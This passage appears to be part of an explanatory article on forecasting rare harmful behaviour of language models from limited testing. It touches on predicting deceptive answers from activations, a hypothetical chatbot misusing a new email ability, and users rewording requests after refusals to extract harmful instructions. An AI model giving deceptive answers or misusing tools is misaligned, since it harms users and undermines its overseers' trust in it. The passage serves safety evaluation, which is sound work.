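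A developer could use these predictions to estimate the risk of a deceptive answer, for example, without generating hundreds of answers to look for one. With the best-known kind of network, this method predicted bad answers more accurately than guessing directly from the prompt's activations for all four groups of behaviour tested, though some of the gains were small. GPT-6 Luna labelled which answers were bad, and the researchers did little to check its labels against people's judgments.

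### New uses and users who adapt

All these methods learn from questions that people or programs have already asked. This did little harm between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, where changes in conversations caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold, but people used those two models in much the same way. Suppose a chatbot gains the ability to send emails, 1 percent of conversations soon involve it, and the chatbot misuses it in 1 percent of those. That would add 10 cases per 100,000 conversations, about as many as GPT-5.4 had for non-violent crime, and earlier conversations would contain no examples to replay.

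Users also change their behaviour in response to the model, as people did during the pandemic. Those who find a new model good at legal work will bring it more, including harder cases. Someone trying to get harmful instructions can reword a request after each refusal, whereas Jones and colleagues tested only requests written in advance. The OpenAI simulation covers a single reply, so it leaves out the user's reaction. Simulating several turns brought no clear improvement in early experiments, but a simulated user may be less persistent than a real one.

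Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure after release and refitting the line as new questions arrive. This would pick up gradual changes in what people ask. It would help less with a harmful use that spreads within a day, or with one where even a single case is unacceptable.
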